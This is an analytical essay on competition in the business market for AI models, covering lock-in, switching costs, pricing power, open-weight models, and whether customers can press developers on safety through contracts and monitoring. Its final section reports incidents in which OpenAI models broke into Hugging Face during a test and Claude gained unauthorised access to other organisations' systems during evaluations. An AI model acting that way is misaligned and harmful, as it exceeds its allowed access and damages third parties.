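These shares could change without many customers leaving. Total spending on models rose from $3.5 billion in late 2024 to $8.4 billion in mid-2025, according to heise online. If Menlo's shares applied to that spending, OpenAI's sales grew from about $1.2 billion to $2.1 billion while it lost the lead, and Anthropic took about 38 per cent of the new spending to OpenAI's 19 per cent. The change of leader shows that lock-in did not steer new spending to OpenAI, but it is little evidence of whether OpenAI's older customers could easily have left.

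Anthropic's further rise in 2026 is also hard to attribute to lock-in alone. In Beggs and Klemperer's model, the seller with more locked-in customers charges more and loses share, but Menlo's figures show the largest seller gaining 15 percentage points in a year. A better product for agents, or economies of scale, would explain that gain more directly.

Such changes become harder when growth slows. AI spending in Kharazian's data rose by 1.65 per cent in October 2026, an annual rate of about 22 per cent, whereas Menlo estimates that total business spending on AI grew more than fivefold in the past year. One month at one group of companies may be a poor guide, but if growth settled near 22 per cent, a challenger would have to win far more of its business from the leaders' existing customers. Switching costs that mattered little in 2024 could then start to protect the leaders.

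#### SpaceXAI's entry

In October 2026, 6.3 per cent of Ramp's businesses were customers of SpaceXAI, the SpaceX division that develops Grok, up from 4.1 per cent in September. Kharazian attributes the growth to a coding product, a popular agent and a large supply of computing power, and expects a three-way race with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Most of these new customers probably added SpaceXAI without dropping their old provider. Over the same month, the share of businesses paying for any AI rose by only one point, Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 points and OpenAI's did not change. Companies' readiness to try a third provider is a good sign for competition, but it isn't yet evidence that they will move their main work to it. SpaceXAI also has far more capital than most start-ups, so its progress fits the view that the cost of building a competitive model keeps out more firms than customers' reluctance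 to try one does.

#### Open-weight models

Open-weight models account for 19 per cent of business usage but only 4 per cent of spending, according to Menlo Ventures. If both figures cover the same customers, a unit of usage costs about 5.6 times as much on a closed model:

(96 ÷ 81) ÷ (4 ÷ 19) ≈ 5.6

The HHI also depends on whether market share is measured by usage or by spending. If the closed providers all charge the same price per unit of usage, Anthropic has about 46 per cent of usage, OpenAI 26 and Google 8. The squares of these shares add up to about 2,900, compared with 4,067 for spending. This may explain part of the gap between Menlo's figures and Du's.

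Revenue shares can also miss competition from open-weight models altogether. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, on American companies' servers. They power an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a summary of a congressional report. Airbnb had not paid a Chinese developer, so Alibaba's share of spending on this work is zero, even though Airbnb might otherwise have bought the work from OpenAI or Anthropic.

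The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China wrote the congressional report. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) describes it as warning that removing Chinese models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. But the report's foreword gives those figures for older technology, such as the Huawei and ZTE network equipment that Congress set aside $5 billion to replace. It says replacing AI models "can take months of work", which is closer to what it takes to move an agent between frontier providers.

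The committees worry most about finding the models. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it inside another product, and the buyer of that product may not know where the model came from. This difficulty matters if a government orders the model's removal, but it doesn't much affect a company that wants a better model, since the company can start with the products it knows about.

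The House Homeland Security Committee also describes a possible version of bargain-then-harvest pricing. Chinese developers sell at a loss with state support, and some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A developer would find it hard to raise prices for customers who already run its model on their own computers, because they can keep using the old version and move to a rival's model later, though they would be more exposed if they depended on updates. For now, open-weight models reduce customers' lock-in to the frontier providers, at least for work that doesn't need the best model.

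### Lock-in through workplace products

Narayanan and Kapur think lock-in is mostly still to come. They argue that selling access to models is a poor business, because several developers sell nearly the same thing at similar cost and customers can move easily. Each seller then gains by slightly undercutting the others, until the price is close to the cost of running the model. They estimate that recovering $4–8 trillion of investment over five years at a 5 per cent net margin would take $16–32 trillion of revenue a year. The upper figure is about a quarter of annual world output.

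Narayanan and Kapur also studied six industries that needed heavy investment, including railways, telecoms and aviation. Most of the companies that built the infrastructure ended up with thin margins. The exceptions were cloud companies, which added managed services and long contracts, and the chip manufacturer TSMC, which has almost no rivals for the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur doubt that one AI developer will gain such a position, so they expect developers to sell products that are harder to replace. These include coding agents, assistants connected to a company's records, engineers sent to redesign a customer's work, and eventually agents that do a whole job. A developer whose agents coordinate work across a customer's other software would be especially hard to replace.

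Frontier developers appear to be moving in this direction. Menlo Ventures reports that sales of their own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. Their share of the coding market therefore rose from about 22 to 71 per cent. But customers on OpenRouter changed models fastest for coding, so a large share of this market may be easy to lose.

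#### Objections to the forecast

The price gap between closed and open-weight models casts doubt on the argument's premise that models are nearly interchangeable and customers can switch at almost no cost. If that were true, few businesses would pay more than five times as much for a closed model. According to Kharazian, the most expensive model lines from Anthropic and OpenAI (Opus, Fable, Sol and Astra) took 69.5 per cent of spending in October. Either customers value the difference in quality or they already face switching costs. Market shares change quickly in Menlo's figures, which favours the quality explanation. If it is right, developers may be able to earn good margins on models for as long as the frontier keeps moving, and would have less need to lock customers in. Narayanan and Kapur would reply that they are describing a later stage, when improvement has slowed.

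Others dispute who will benefit. Narayanan and Kapur cite Luis Garicano and Jesús Saa-Requejo, who expect the profits to go to chip and hardware suppliers and to the companies that deploy AI inside businesses. The research firm SemiAnalysis thinks that scarce computing power will keep developers' margins high even without lock-in. Mihir Kshirsagar, a colleague of Narayanan at Princeton, agrees that lock-in is the aim but thinks alliances such as Microsoft's with OpenAI are the main way to achieve it. If so, cloud companies might gain as much as developers.

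Existing software companies may be the most serious obstacle. They already have contracts with customers and hold the customer records that a workplace agent needs. Menlo's figures for IT and human resources suggest that these advantages matter a lot outside coding. Lock-in could then grow, as Narayanan and Kapur expect, but strengthen Microsoft or Salesforce more than OpenAI or Anthropic.

Developers that sell finished products also compete with the companies that build on their models, which gives those companies a reason to keep an alternative. Brookings describes how Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf's access to Claude in 2025, when OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Cursor, a coding tool built largely on Anthropic's models, now competes with Claude Code. Its maker is one of the three companies the House committees found using Chinese models, though it is unclear whether competition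 with Anthropic was the reason. Brookings concludes that cutting off competitors may not work while equally capable models are available elsewhere, but warns that the leading developers already have policies that allow it and might all enforce them.

### Data that would settle the question

The most informative comparison of new and existing customers would use records that follow the same businesses across several providers around the release of a better model. Suppose provider A has half of both new and existing customers before a rival releases such a model, and its share of new customers then falls to 20 per cent. If A still has 45 per cent of comparable existing customers a year later, up to 25 points of that share are due to their having chosen A before. If A has 25 per cent of them, at most five points are.

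Researchers would need to make this comparison separately for API access, coding agents and workplace agents. If Narayanan and Kapur are right, the gap between new and existing customers should be small for API access and much larger for agents that have worked inside a company for a year. Researchers would also need to compare what new and existing customers pay for the same product, since a provider that is harvesting will charge existing customers more or give them smaller discounts.

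Forced departures would also help, because a company that loses access has to switch whether or not it wants to. Windsurf's engineers could say how long it took to replace Claude and how many customers they lost in the meantime. Ramp and the cloud companies probably hold much of the payment data, but Ramp cannot see what a customer does with a model, and the cloud companies sell models themselves.

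## Who has the upper hand on price and terms, providers or customers?

Market shares show which providers customers buy from, but not the price and terms they had to accept. Those depend largely on what each side could do if they failed to agree.

The travel company pays its provider $15,000 a month, and a rival would do the same work for $12,000. Leaving costs a net $12,000, or $1,000 a month if the company spreads it over a year, so the company would rather leave than pay more than $13,000. Suppose it costs the provider $7,000 a month to serve the company. Any price between $7,000 and $13,000 then suits both sides better than parting. The Nash solution, a standard benchmark in bargaining theory, splits the gain equally:

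price = (a + r + s/T) ÷ 2

where a is the least the provider would accept, r is the rival's price, s is the net switching cost and T is the number of months over which the customer spreads it. Here the price comes to $10,000.

If switching were free, the price would be $9,500 a month instead of $10,000, so lock-in is worth $500 a month to the provider. A shortage of computing power could be worth more. If the provider could sell the same capacity to someone else for $12,000, it would accept no less from this customer, and the price would rise to $12,500.

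Most customers pay the published price without negotiating. But the threat of customers leaving affects that price too, since a provider that sets it too high loses those who can switch most easily.

### Falling prices

Kharazian found that the average price Ramp's businesses paid per million tokens fell by 21 per cent in one month in the autumn of 2026, while their AI spending rose by 1.65 per cent. If both figures cover the same purchases, token use rose by about 29 per cent. The price fall probably wasn't mainly due to customers moving to cheaper models, because the share of spending on the most expensive model lines rose slightly over the same month.

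Better models also reduced what customers pay per completed task. Claude Opus 5.5 cut that cost by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, according to SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026).

Companies had been complaining about their bills for months. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) cites a Bain survey, published around the start of June, in which 40 per cent of nearly 1,000 companies said AI had cut their costs by less than 10 per cent. OpenAI's Sam Altman called concern about costs the fairest criticism of AI so far.

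The price cuts don't prove that customers bargained well, since developers' costs may have fallen. But a seller with locked-in customers has little reason to pass on savings unless its rivals' costs fall too, as in the two-year example of switching costs. Cuts this large suggest that several developers can now serve customers more cheaply and that enough customers would switch to the cheapest one.

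Anthropic estimated that its price cuts cost it about $600 million in revenue between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. That is roughly 3.5 per cent of the third quarter's $17 billion. Revenue still grew by $5.4 billion, down from $6.8 billion the quarter before, so the cuts explain less than half of the slowdown.

### How much do providers depend on a few customers?

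The top 1 per cent of Ramp's businesses seem to have little bargaining power individually, although together they supply 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from the whole group. Ramp covers more than 85,000 businesses, so the top 1 per cent is about 850 firms. On average, each supplies less than a tenth of 1 per cent of that revenue, and a developer would hardly notice if one left.

These firms matter much more if they all cut back together. Kharazian notes that most are venture-backed technology, finance and technical-services companies, and that their spending is highly correlated. A shortage of venture funding could therefore reduce developers' revenue more than any one customer's bargaining. The firms' median spending fell by 13 per cent in August 2026, from $9,873 per employee in July, but reached $10,200 in October. Ramp warns that the figure is volatile because the group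 is small.

Anthropic's figures, updated on 2 November as part of its plan to go public, show more concentration among its very largest customers. The table uses Sacra's summary of these figures. The averages are calculated from the totals, and the second group includes the five largest customers.

| Anthropic's customers | Share of revenue | Average per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest | About 25% of the first nine months of 2026 | $1.7 billion over nine months |
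| More than 11,900 that each brought in at least $100,000 over a year | 74% of the year to September 2026 | $2.2 million a year |
| About 40 million others | 26% of the year to September 2026 | $230 a year |

The travel company, at $180,000 a year, would belong to the second group but supply only about 0.0005 per cent of Anthropic's revenue. The five largest customers supply about 5 per cent each on average, and none supplies more than 10 per cent. A customer of that size can probably get a senior executive to reopen a contract. The five customers' combined share fell to 21 per cent in the third quarter, so Anthropic is becoming less dependent on them. It still warned investors that a drop in demand from its largest customers could harm the business.

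Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which usually means that a group of customers now spends about nine times what the same group spent a year earlier. The figure can be this high even if many customers left. For example, if ten customers each spent $1 million last year, and five left while the other five now spend $18 million each, net revenue retention is 900 per cent.

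### Computing costs that Anthropic owes either way

As Kahn points out, Anthropic has committed to buying computing power for years to come, while many of its customers can cut their usage at short notice. According to Sacra, its commitments to cloud companies and for leased equipment came to about $895.4 billion by November, nearly half of it due after 2030. About $69.8 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate.

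By September, Anthropic's customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, up from $10.8 billion in June. Revenue grew faster, so these commitments fell from about 93 per cent of quarterly revenue to about 81 per cent. Anthropic's push for multi-year contracts has therefore not yet kept up with its growth, and most customers are still free to leave.

If Anthropic had paid for computing power it couldn't use, its negotiating position would be weaker, because almost any price would be better than leaving the machines idle. In the travel company example, the least the provider would accept might fall from $7,000 to almost nothing. So far, Anthropic has had the opposite problem. It bought $5 billion of short-term computing power in the third quarter, which turned the second quarter's $974 million operating profit into a $567 million loss (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3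 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If it needed some of that capacity to serve customers, losing a customer would have let it buy less of its most expensive computing power.

Anthropic also has enough money to wait for better terms. Sacra puts its cash, short-term investments and available credit at $146.6 billion, about twice what it owes for computing over the coming year. A developer with less money would be under more pressure to accept customers' terms.

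### Terms that customers cannot negotiate

Customers have less influence over access to new models than over price. In *The Price of Entry to the Frontier*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) argues that developers now choose which customers may use their strongest models. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to organisations it had approved. Its sister model Fable was unavailable outside the United States for about three weeks from mid-June, after a government export order. It returned with processing confined to the United States at a 10 per cent surcharge. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The essay has no data on how many customers lost business, but a company that had built on Fable could do little about the surcharge except move to another model.

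Providers' standard terms also restrict what customers may build. Anthropic bars customers from using its services to build a "competing product or service" without its approval, according to Brookings. Google's and OpenAI's equivalent terms cover only competing models. Anthropic sells tools for coding, legal work and finance, so this restriction could apply to many of the software companies that buy its models.

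Anthropic has enforced these terms against other AI developers as well as Windsurf. It cut off OpenAI in August 2025, after OpenAI used Claude to test GPT-5, and xAI in January 2026, after xAI had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor. Enforcement can cost a provider revenue, though. Anthropic estimated that customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms accounted for 5 to 7 per cent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion.

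#### OpenAI and Cursor

SpaceX, which owns xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026. On 28 August OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* proposes a shutoff date of 12 November and rules out supplying future models, including Astra. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Twitter had broken a contract after Elon Musk bought the company and Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms.

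The contract gave OpenAI only a limited time to cancel after a change of owner, so OpenAI would have lost that right if it had waited to see how SpaceX behaved. OpenAI also competes with SpaceX, so it had a commercial reason to cancel as well as the stated one. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

Neither side stood to lose much. Cursor said OpenAI's models handled about 5 per cent of its traffic, and Anthropic increased Cursor's allocation of Claude the same day, according to Tunguz. Cursor could also use Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceXAI in July, and its own Composer 2.5, built on an open-weight Chinese model. A company that got 90 per cent of its answers from OpenAI would have had about eleven weeks to rebuild most of its product.

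Cursor's users may keep some access to OpenAI's models by using their own API keys, but those keys cannot replace features that depend on Cursor's own supply (Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*).

The law gives little help to companies whose provider stops supplying them. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* that European rules on switching between cloud services protect customers who leave a provider, but not those whose provider cuts them off. In the United States, even a monopolist may often lawfully refuse to supply a competitor, according to Brookings.

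### When does it pay to worsen a rival's access?

A provider can also harm a customer that competes with it without cutting it off, for example by giving it slower answers or tighter usage limits. Whether this is profitable depends on where the customer's users go.

Suppose a coding tool with 1,000 users buys its model from a provider that also sells its own coding agent. The provider makes $10 a month on each of the tool's users and $30 on each user of its agent. If it slows the tool's answers and 100 users leave, it loses $1,000 a month. If 40 of them move to its agent, it gains $1,200, a net gain of $200. If only 30 do, it gains $900 and is $100 worse off. With these margins, worsening access is profitable when more than a third of the users who leave choose the provider's own product.

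If the tool sends its requests through a router, it can move work to another provider when the answers slow down, instead of losing users. Moving the work of just 20 of the remaining 900 users would cost the original provider another $200 and erase its gain. The tool would probably move much more work than that, and fewer users would leave.

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, sets out this trade-off formally. One provider sells access to several rival applications, chooses how good a service each receives, and runs an application of its own. It gives its own application better service than its rivals when

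αmS[(1 − S) + s] > pρη/q

The left side is the extra profit on the provider's own application, and the right side is the revenue it loses when rivals buy less access. On the left, α is the share of an application's quality that depends on the model, m is the provider's margin on its own application, S is that application's market share and s is each rival's share. On the right, p is the price of access, ρ is the chance that a rival buys it, q is the quality of service the rival receives, and η measures how strongly ρ responds to q.

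Besanson's η covers rivals that close, change provider or move only part of their work. Routers make it easier to change provider or move part of the work, so they raise η and the cost of discriminating against rivals. A provider has more incentive to discriminate when it earns more from its own product, and less when it earns more from access.

The inequality describes favouritism more than sabotage. The (1 − S) term comes from improving the provider's own product, and the s term from taking a rival's customers by making that rival's service worse. If the provider has half the market and each rival has 5 per cent, the first term is ten times the second. The provider may also be able to favour its own product without changing the API, by training its models to work best in its own harness.

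Besanson applies the model to four companies and finds the strongest incentives at Google and OpenAI. I would give these estimates little weight. Besanson reports a gap of 0.27, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the quality of Google's own service and its rivals'. With the values Besanson uses for Google, the formula cannot produce a gap above about 0.08, whatever Google's market share. The model also has only one provider, so it leaves out competitors stepping in, as Anthropic did at Cursor.

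#### Treating customers worse later

A provider may treat its rivals well until they depend on it. In Besanson's two-period version, rivals first build on the provider's model, and the provider then worsens their service until staying is worth no more to them than leaving. Suppose a rival's tool earns $100,000 a month with equal service. With another provider it would earn $90,000 a month, minus a switching cost equivalent to $30,000 a month. The provider can therefore worsen its service until the tool earns only $60,000 a month, which is harvesting through quality instead of price. If the tool could switch freely, it would leave once its monthly earnings fell below $90,000.

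Besanson also considers a provider that withholds its strongest model from most customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos, which only about a dozen partners could use in April 2026. Besanson argues that the provider gains for as long as it withholds the model. That seems too strong, because a rival can release a comparable model, and frontier versions on OpenRouter typically lose half their share of revenue within twelve weeks. Besanson accepts that restricting a dangerous model can benefit society. Outsiders may therefore find it hard to tell a safety restriction from an attempt to hold back competitors.

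As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than competing tools. Besanson suggests testing this by comparing the speed, usage limits and features that Claude Code and those tools get, and customers could run much of that test themselves.

### Large firms, small firms and companies that build on one model

Large customers have the best position on price. Many already use several providers, so they can give the next project to another one without moving existing work. They can lose this advantage by committing to a minimum spend over several years in return for a discount. With average prices falling by a fifth in a month, a fixed rate that looks cheap at signing could soon be above the market price, unless the discount applies to future list prices.

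Small firms can't negotiate, but they benefit when larger customers' threats to switch help keep published prices down. They also have less reason to shop around. The median business in Ramp's data spends about $16 a month per employee on AI. At that rate, a 20 per cent saving is worth about $160 a month to a firm of 50 people. If switching took one day of an engineer's time at $1,000, the firm would need about six months to recover the cost. A provider could probably raise such a firm's price a little without losing it.

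Software companies that build their products on one model face the greatest risk, because the provider can raise their main cost, limit their access and enter their market. But they also know how to change models, and some do. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites.

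The customers of software companies can have less choice of AI model than the companies themselves. In August 2026 Salesforce made Claude the default model in its agent products and in Slack. Tunguz argues that when a platform builds in one provider's model, its buyers need bargaining power even to switch models. A small company that uses Salesforce would have to ask Salesforce, which owns a stake in Anthropic, for a different model.

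### Who holds power now

In late 2026, customers have the upper hand on price, especially large customers and software companies that can use several models. Providers have the upper hand on terms, above all on access to their newest models and in dealing with customers that compete with them. Customers can resist being cut off mainly because other developers want their business.

Open-weight models give customers another alternative, but their licence terms are becoming stricter too. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, released GLM-5.3 in August under a licence that requires the largest hosting companies to pass a security review before offering the model commercially. Smaller hosts do not need a review, so most customers could still get the model.

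The balance on price could shift towards providers if one developer kept a clear lead for a year or more, or if demand again outran the supply of computing power. It could shift further towards customers if growth slowed while the capacity Anthropic has ordered kept arriving. Anthropic would then need to find uses for that capacity, and customers with short contracts could demand lower prices, while those with multi-year minimums would have to wait until their contracts ended.

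## Can locked-in customers still press a developer on safety?

Customers can see a model's price, but they can't easily see how carefully the developer tested it or how often it fails. To press for a safer model, they first have to look for problems, which is worth the trouble only if they can act on what they find. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) uses an economic model to show how switching costs weaken customers' leverage over safety.

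### From lock-in to weaker monitoring

The model has one developer, one customer and a regulator. The developer moves first and chooses t, how easy its system is to audit, and e, how much it does to reduce harm. The customer adopts the system if t meets a minimum standard, then chooses m, how closely to monitor it. If harm occurs and usable evidence of it comes to light, the regulator fines the developer.

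Without any effort by the developer, the chance of harm is θ. Its effort lowers that chance to q = θ − e. The chance of usable evidence is p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm), where α and β measure how much auditability and monitoring contribute. Once the customer has adopted the system, the payoffs are

developer: B − (cost of t) − (cost of e) − λF × q × (p + Δ)

customer: V − I − (cost of m) − κ × q × [1 − p × δ/(1 + s)]

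The developer gains B from the sale, and the last term is its expected fines. λF sets the scale of the fines, and Δ is the extra exposure from independent auditors, who don't need evidence from the developer or the customer. The customer gets value V from the system and pays I to integrate it. κ measures how much of any harm falls on the customer, and δ is the fraction of its loss that the customer could recover with evidence if switching were free.

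The switching cost s shrinks that fraction from δ to δ/(1 + s). Suppose the travel company's agent sometimes refunds the wrong person, and δ is 1. If the company can prove the fault, it recovers its whole loss when s is 0, half when s is 1 and a tenth when s is 9. The developer has less reason to compensate a customer that probably won't leave. With less to recover, the company has less reason to pay someone to read the agent's logs, so it checks fewer of them. The regulator then gets less evidence, and the developer spends less on reducing harm because it expects fewer fines.

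The developer also makes its system no easier to audit than the minimum standard requires, since doing more would cost money, win no customers and make fines more likely. Burnat and Davidson call the result proxy compliance, meaning that the developer meets the visible standard but does less to reduce harm than would be best for society.

In their worked example, θ is 0.6, the minimum standard is 0.2 and the other parameters equal 1. Each cost is half the square of the amount chosen. The two choices then satisfy

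m = (0.6 − e) × exp(−0.2 − m) ÷ (1 + s)

e = 1 − exp(−0.2 − m) ÷ (1 + m) + Δ

where e cannot exceed 0.6. The division by 1 + m reflects a second benefit to the developer from reducing harm, which is that its customer monitors less.

With s = 9 and no outside audit, the customer hardly monitors, the developer lowers the chance of harm by 0.23, and expected harm is 0.60 − 0.23 = 0.37. With s = 1, the customer monitors about three times as much and expected harm falls to 0.27. Adding an outside audit of strength 1 reduces expected harm to 0, and the customer stops monitoring because there is nothing left to find. The table also covers free switching and a customer with no recourse, using the same equations.

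| Switching cost | Outside audit (Δ) | Monitoring (m) | Harm reduction (e) | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| So high that the customer has no recourse | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |

Even free switching leaves half the harm that a customer with no recourse would face. Outside audit can remove all the harm. In this example a Δ of about 0.42 is enough at any switching cost, so the audit in the last row would have worked equally well with s = 9. Mandatory incident reporting and liability for actual harm enter the developer's calculation in the same way, and could have the same effect if they were strong enough.

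Burnat and Davidson warn that audits can become another form of proxy compliance, because auditors and developers may both benefit from an appearance of rigour. An audit adds to Δ only if the auditors have independent access and can publish their findings, and the regulator acts on them.

### What the model leaves out

Burnat and Davidson's numbers are illustrative and not fitted to any market. A switching cost of 9 isn't a sum of money, so nobody can say whether the travel company's net cost of $12,000 is closer to 1 or to 9. The direction of the effect is firmer, since in the model a higher switching cost means less monitoring and more harm whenever the customer bears some of the harm and the developer hasn't already eliminated it.

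The customer in the model influences the developer only by helping the regulator find evidence. If the regulator never imposed fines, the developer would do nothing to reduce harm, however closely the customer watched. Real customers can also cost a developer money by leaving, using its AI less, or choosing a rival from the start. The model has only one developer, so it leaves out these threats and probably understates customers' power where several developers compete. But even a customer that can easily leave gains little by doing so if every developer has similar problems.

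A switching cost may also deter customers from moving to a safer rival even if it is too small to deter them from moving to a cheaper one. Suppose the travel company thinks its current model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $500,000 data breach, and a rival's model has half that chance. At equal prices, switching would save the company an expected $2,500 a year, so it would take almost five years to recover the $12,000 switching cost. If the rival were 20 per cent cheaper, the company would recover that cost in four months.

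The customer also has to bear enough of the harm to have a reason to monitor. In the model, a customer that can switch freely but bears only a tenth of the harm monitors as little as one that bears all of it and faces a switching cost of 9. Expected harm is 0.37 in both cases. If the customer bears none of the harm, it doesn't monitor at all, and expected harm is 0.42 whatever the switching cost.

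### Safety terms in contracts

Lawyers advising buyers largely agree on what to ask for. Lewis Silkin's *Global Legal Insights new chapter on AI procurement is now out* (2026) lists audit rights, controls on bias, procedures for reporting incidents and rules for changing the model. It also suggests that boards ask how they would pause or decommission a system safely. Advice in the National Law Review also recommends asking for notice of safety incidents and model updates.

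Buyers seem to be getting rights to information more easily than rights to compensation. *AI Clauses in Commercial Contracts* (2026), a guide from the contract-software company Thoughtriver, lists audit rights and incident notification among the clauses that are becoming standard, and accuracy warranties and liability for a model's false statements among those still in dispute. In Burnat and Davidson's terms, audit rights and incident notification make monitoring easier, while warranties and liability give customers recourse. Without recourse, customers can still find problems but have less reason to look for them.

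How much a customer can recover depends on the liability cap. If the travel company's contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees, or $180,000, the company would bear $320,000 of the loss from a $500,000 breach. The National Law Review describes a compromise called a "supercap", which multiplies the ordinary limit for certain kinds of harm, such as data breaches. A supercap of three times the annual fees would cover the whole loss.

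Sophisticated buyers have been pushing for performance warranties, audit rights and liability that depends on outcomes, according to Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026). Vendors resist some of these terms, though the firm sees a slow shift in deals where AI does critical work. Lewis Silkin notes that large model providers rarely negotiate, so few customers of the frontier providers can negotiate such terms. Clauses that are becoming standard elsewhere may therefore be common mainly in contracts with smaller suppliers.

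Buyers too small to negotiate alone can ask for the same terms together, as SAP's user groups did over support fees. Public bodies can use model clauses from the EU and the Australian government, and a template agreement from the GovAI Coalition, all included in the Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses*. The Partnership warns that unrealistic demands for transparency or accuracy can prolong negotiations or end them.

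Audit rights are also of little use to a customer that doesn't watch its own agents. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 47 per cent of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an AI agent in the past year, and detecting and responding to one could take hours or days.

Customers can put pressure on a provider without switching, by using its agents less. *Security chiefs hit brakes on risky agentic AI roll-out* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that most of 250 senior security professionals surveyed in December 2025 said they were slowing agent projects. Apono, the security company that published the survey, has an interest in such findings. ITPro's *Three quarters of firms have halted AI projects* also cites safety and security as the reasons for halting projects. Since most enterprise customers pay by usage, a stalled project immediately reduces the provider's revenue. However,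 the surveyed professionals were worried about agents' access to their own data and workflows, so they had good reason to act.

### Did business customers leave after the break-ins?

In July 2026 two of OpenAI's frontier models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test for which OpenAI had deliberately reduced some of their restrictions on hacking. *OpenAI Hugging Face Hack Shows Autonomous Threats Are 'No Longer Theoretical'* (Alspach, 2026) describes OpenAI's admission, which *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) dates to 21 July. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during Anthropic's evaluations (Newsquawk, *Anthropic says it is investigating three real world incidents*). Anthropic's disclosures began on 30 July and covered four cases by 9 September, so August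 was the first full month in which business customers could react to both companies' incidents.

Neither company's business adoption fell in August. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that in June, before the disclosures, 39.5 per cent of businesses in the payment data paid OpenAI and 42.4 per cent paid Anthropic. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* gives August figures of 39.8 and 43.8 per cent, and both were higher still by October. The only dip was in September, when Anthropic's share was about a tenth of a point below August's, a change too small to mean much.

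The index can show a sudden loss. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that OpenAI's share fell by 2.9 points in April. But a small reaction would be hard to see. If one in a hundred of the roughly 34,000 Ramp businesses that pay OpenAI had left in August over the break-in, OpenAI's share would have fallen by 0.4 points, and a similar number of new customers would have hidden the loss. If one in ten had left, the share would have fallen by four points. A mass departure is therefore very unlikely, but a modest one is possible.

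*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) explains that Ramp also counts any payment during the month as adoption. A company that cut its use of OpenAI's models by 90 per cent would still count as a customer, though spending figures would show the cut. Ramp attributes the heaviest users' dip in August to summer holidays, price cuts and companies making cheaper models the default. The recovery by October would be surprising if many large customers had lost trust in their providers.

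Several other changes that summer make the effect of the break-ins hard to isolate:

- **Price cuts.** OpenAI and Anthropic both cut prices in the weeks around the disclosures. Ramp's effective price per million tokens fell to $0.68, from a peak of $1.15 in March. Lower prices would have kept some customers who might otherwise have left.
- **New models.** Many developers were moving to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while businesses were slow to take up Anthropic's Fable 5. Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів*, relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic among Ramp's customers in the third quarter, even though its break-in had come to light first.
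- **Similar incidents at rivals.** A customer that left OpenAI for Anthropic in July would soon have learned that Claude had done much the same thing. Anthropic told investors in October that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could hurt its business, as Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reported.

Lock-in could also explain why customers stayed, especially those with agents. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reported an August survey in which 53 of the 162 enterprises that named a primary agent platform chose OpenAI's, 39 chose Google's and 18 chose Anthropic's. Companies that had already built on OpenAI's platform would have needed weeks to move. But the survey is equally consistent with customers staying because they didn't think the break-in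 affected them. Security professionals interviewed for Tredger (2026), *Hugging Face incident charged up interest in agentic AI, say pros*, thought the incident had changed how companies talked about agents without reducing their enthusiasm.

*The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (Forlini, 2026) puts the cost of the break-in to OpenAI in the millions, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. To find out whether safety concerns drove any customers away, researchers would need to ask companies that cut their spending why they did so, and compare those that use agents heavily with those that only use chat.

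### Harm to people outside the contract

OpenAI's customers had little direct reason to punish it, because the harm fell on other organisations. The attack affected Hugging Face and two other enterprise technology companies, according to The Stack's *OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face affected two other enterprise tech companies*. For a typical customer, κ was close to zero, and lower switching costs make no difference in that case in Burnat and Davidson's model. The audit clauses that lawyers recommend would not have helped much either, because they mostly cover security and the handling of the customer's data, while the attack came from an unreleased model in OpenAI's own tests.

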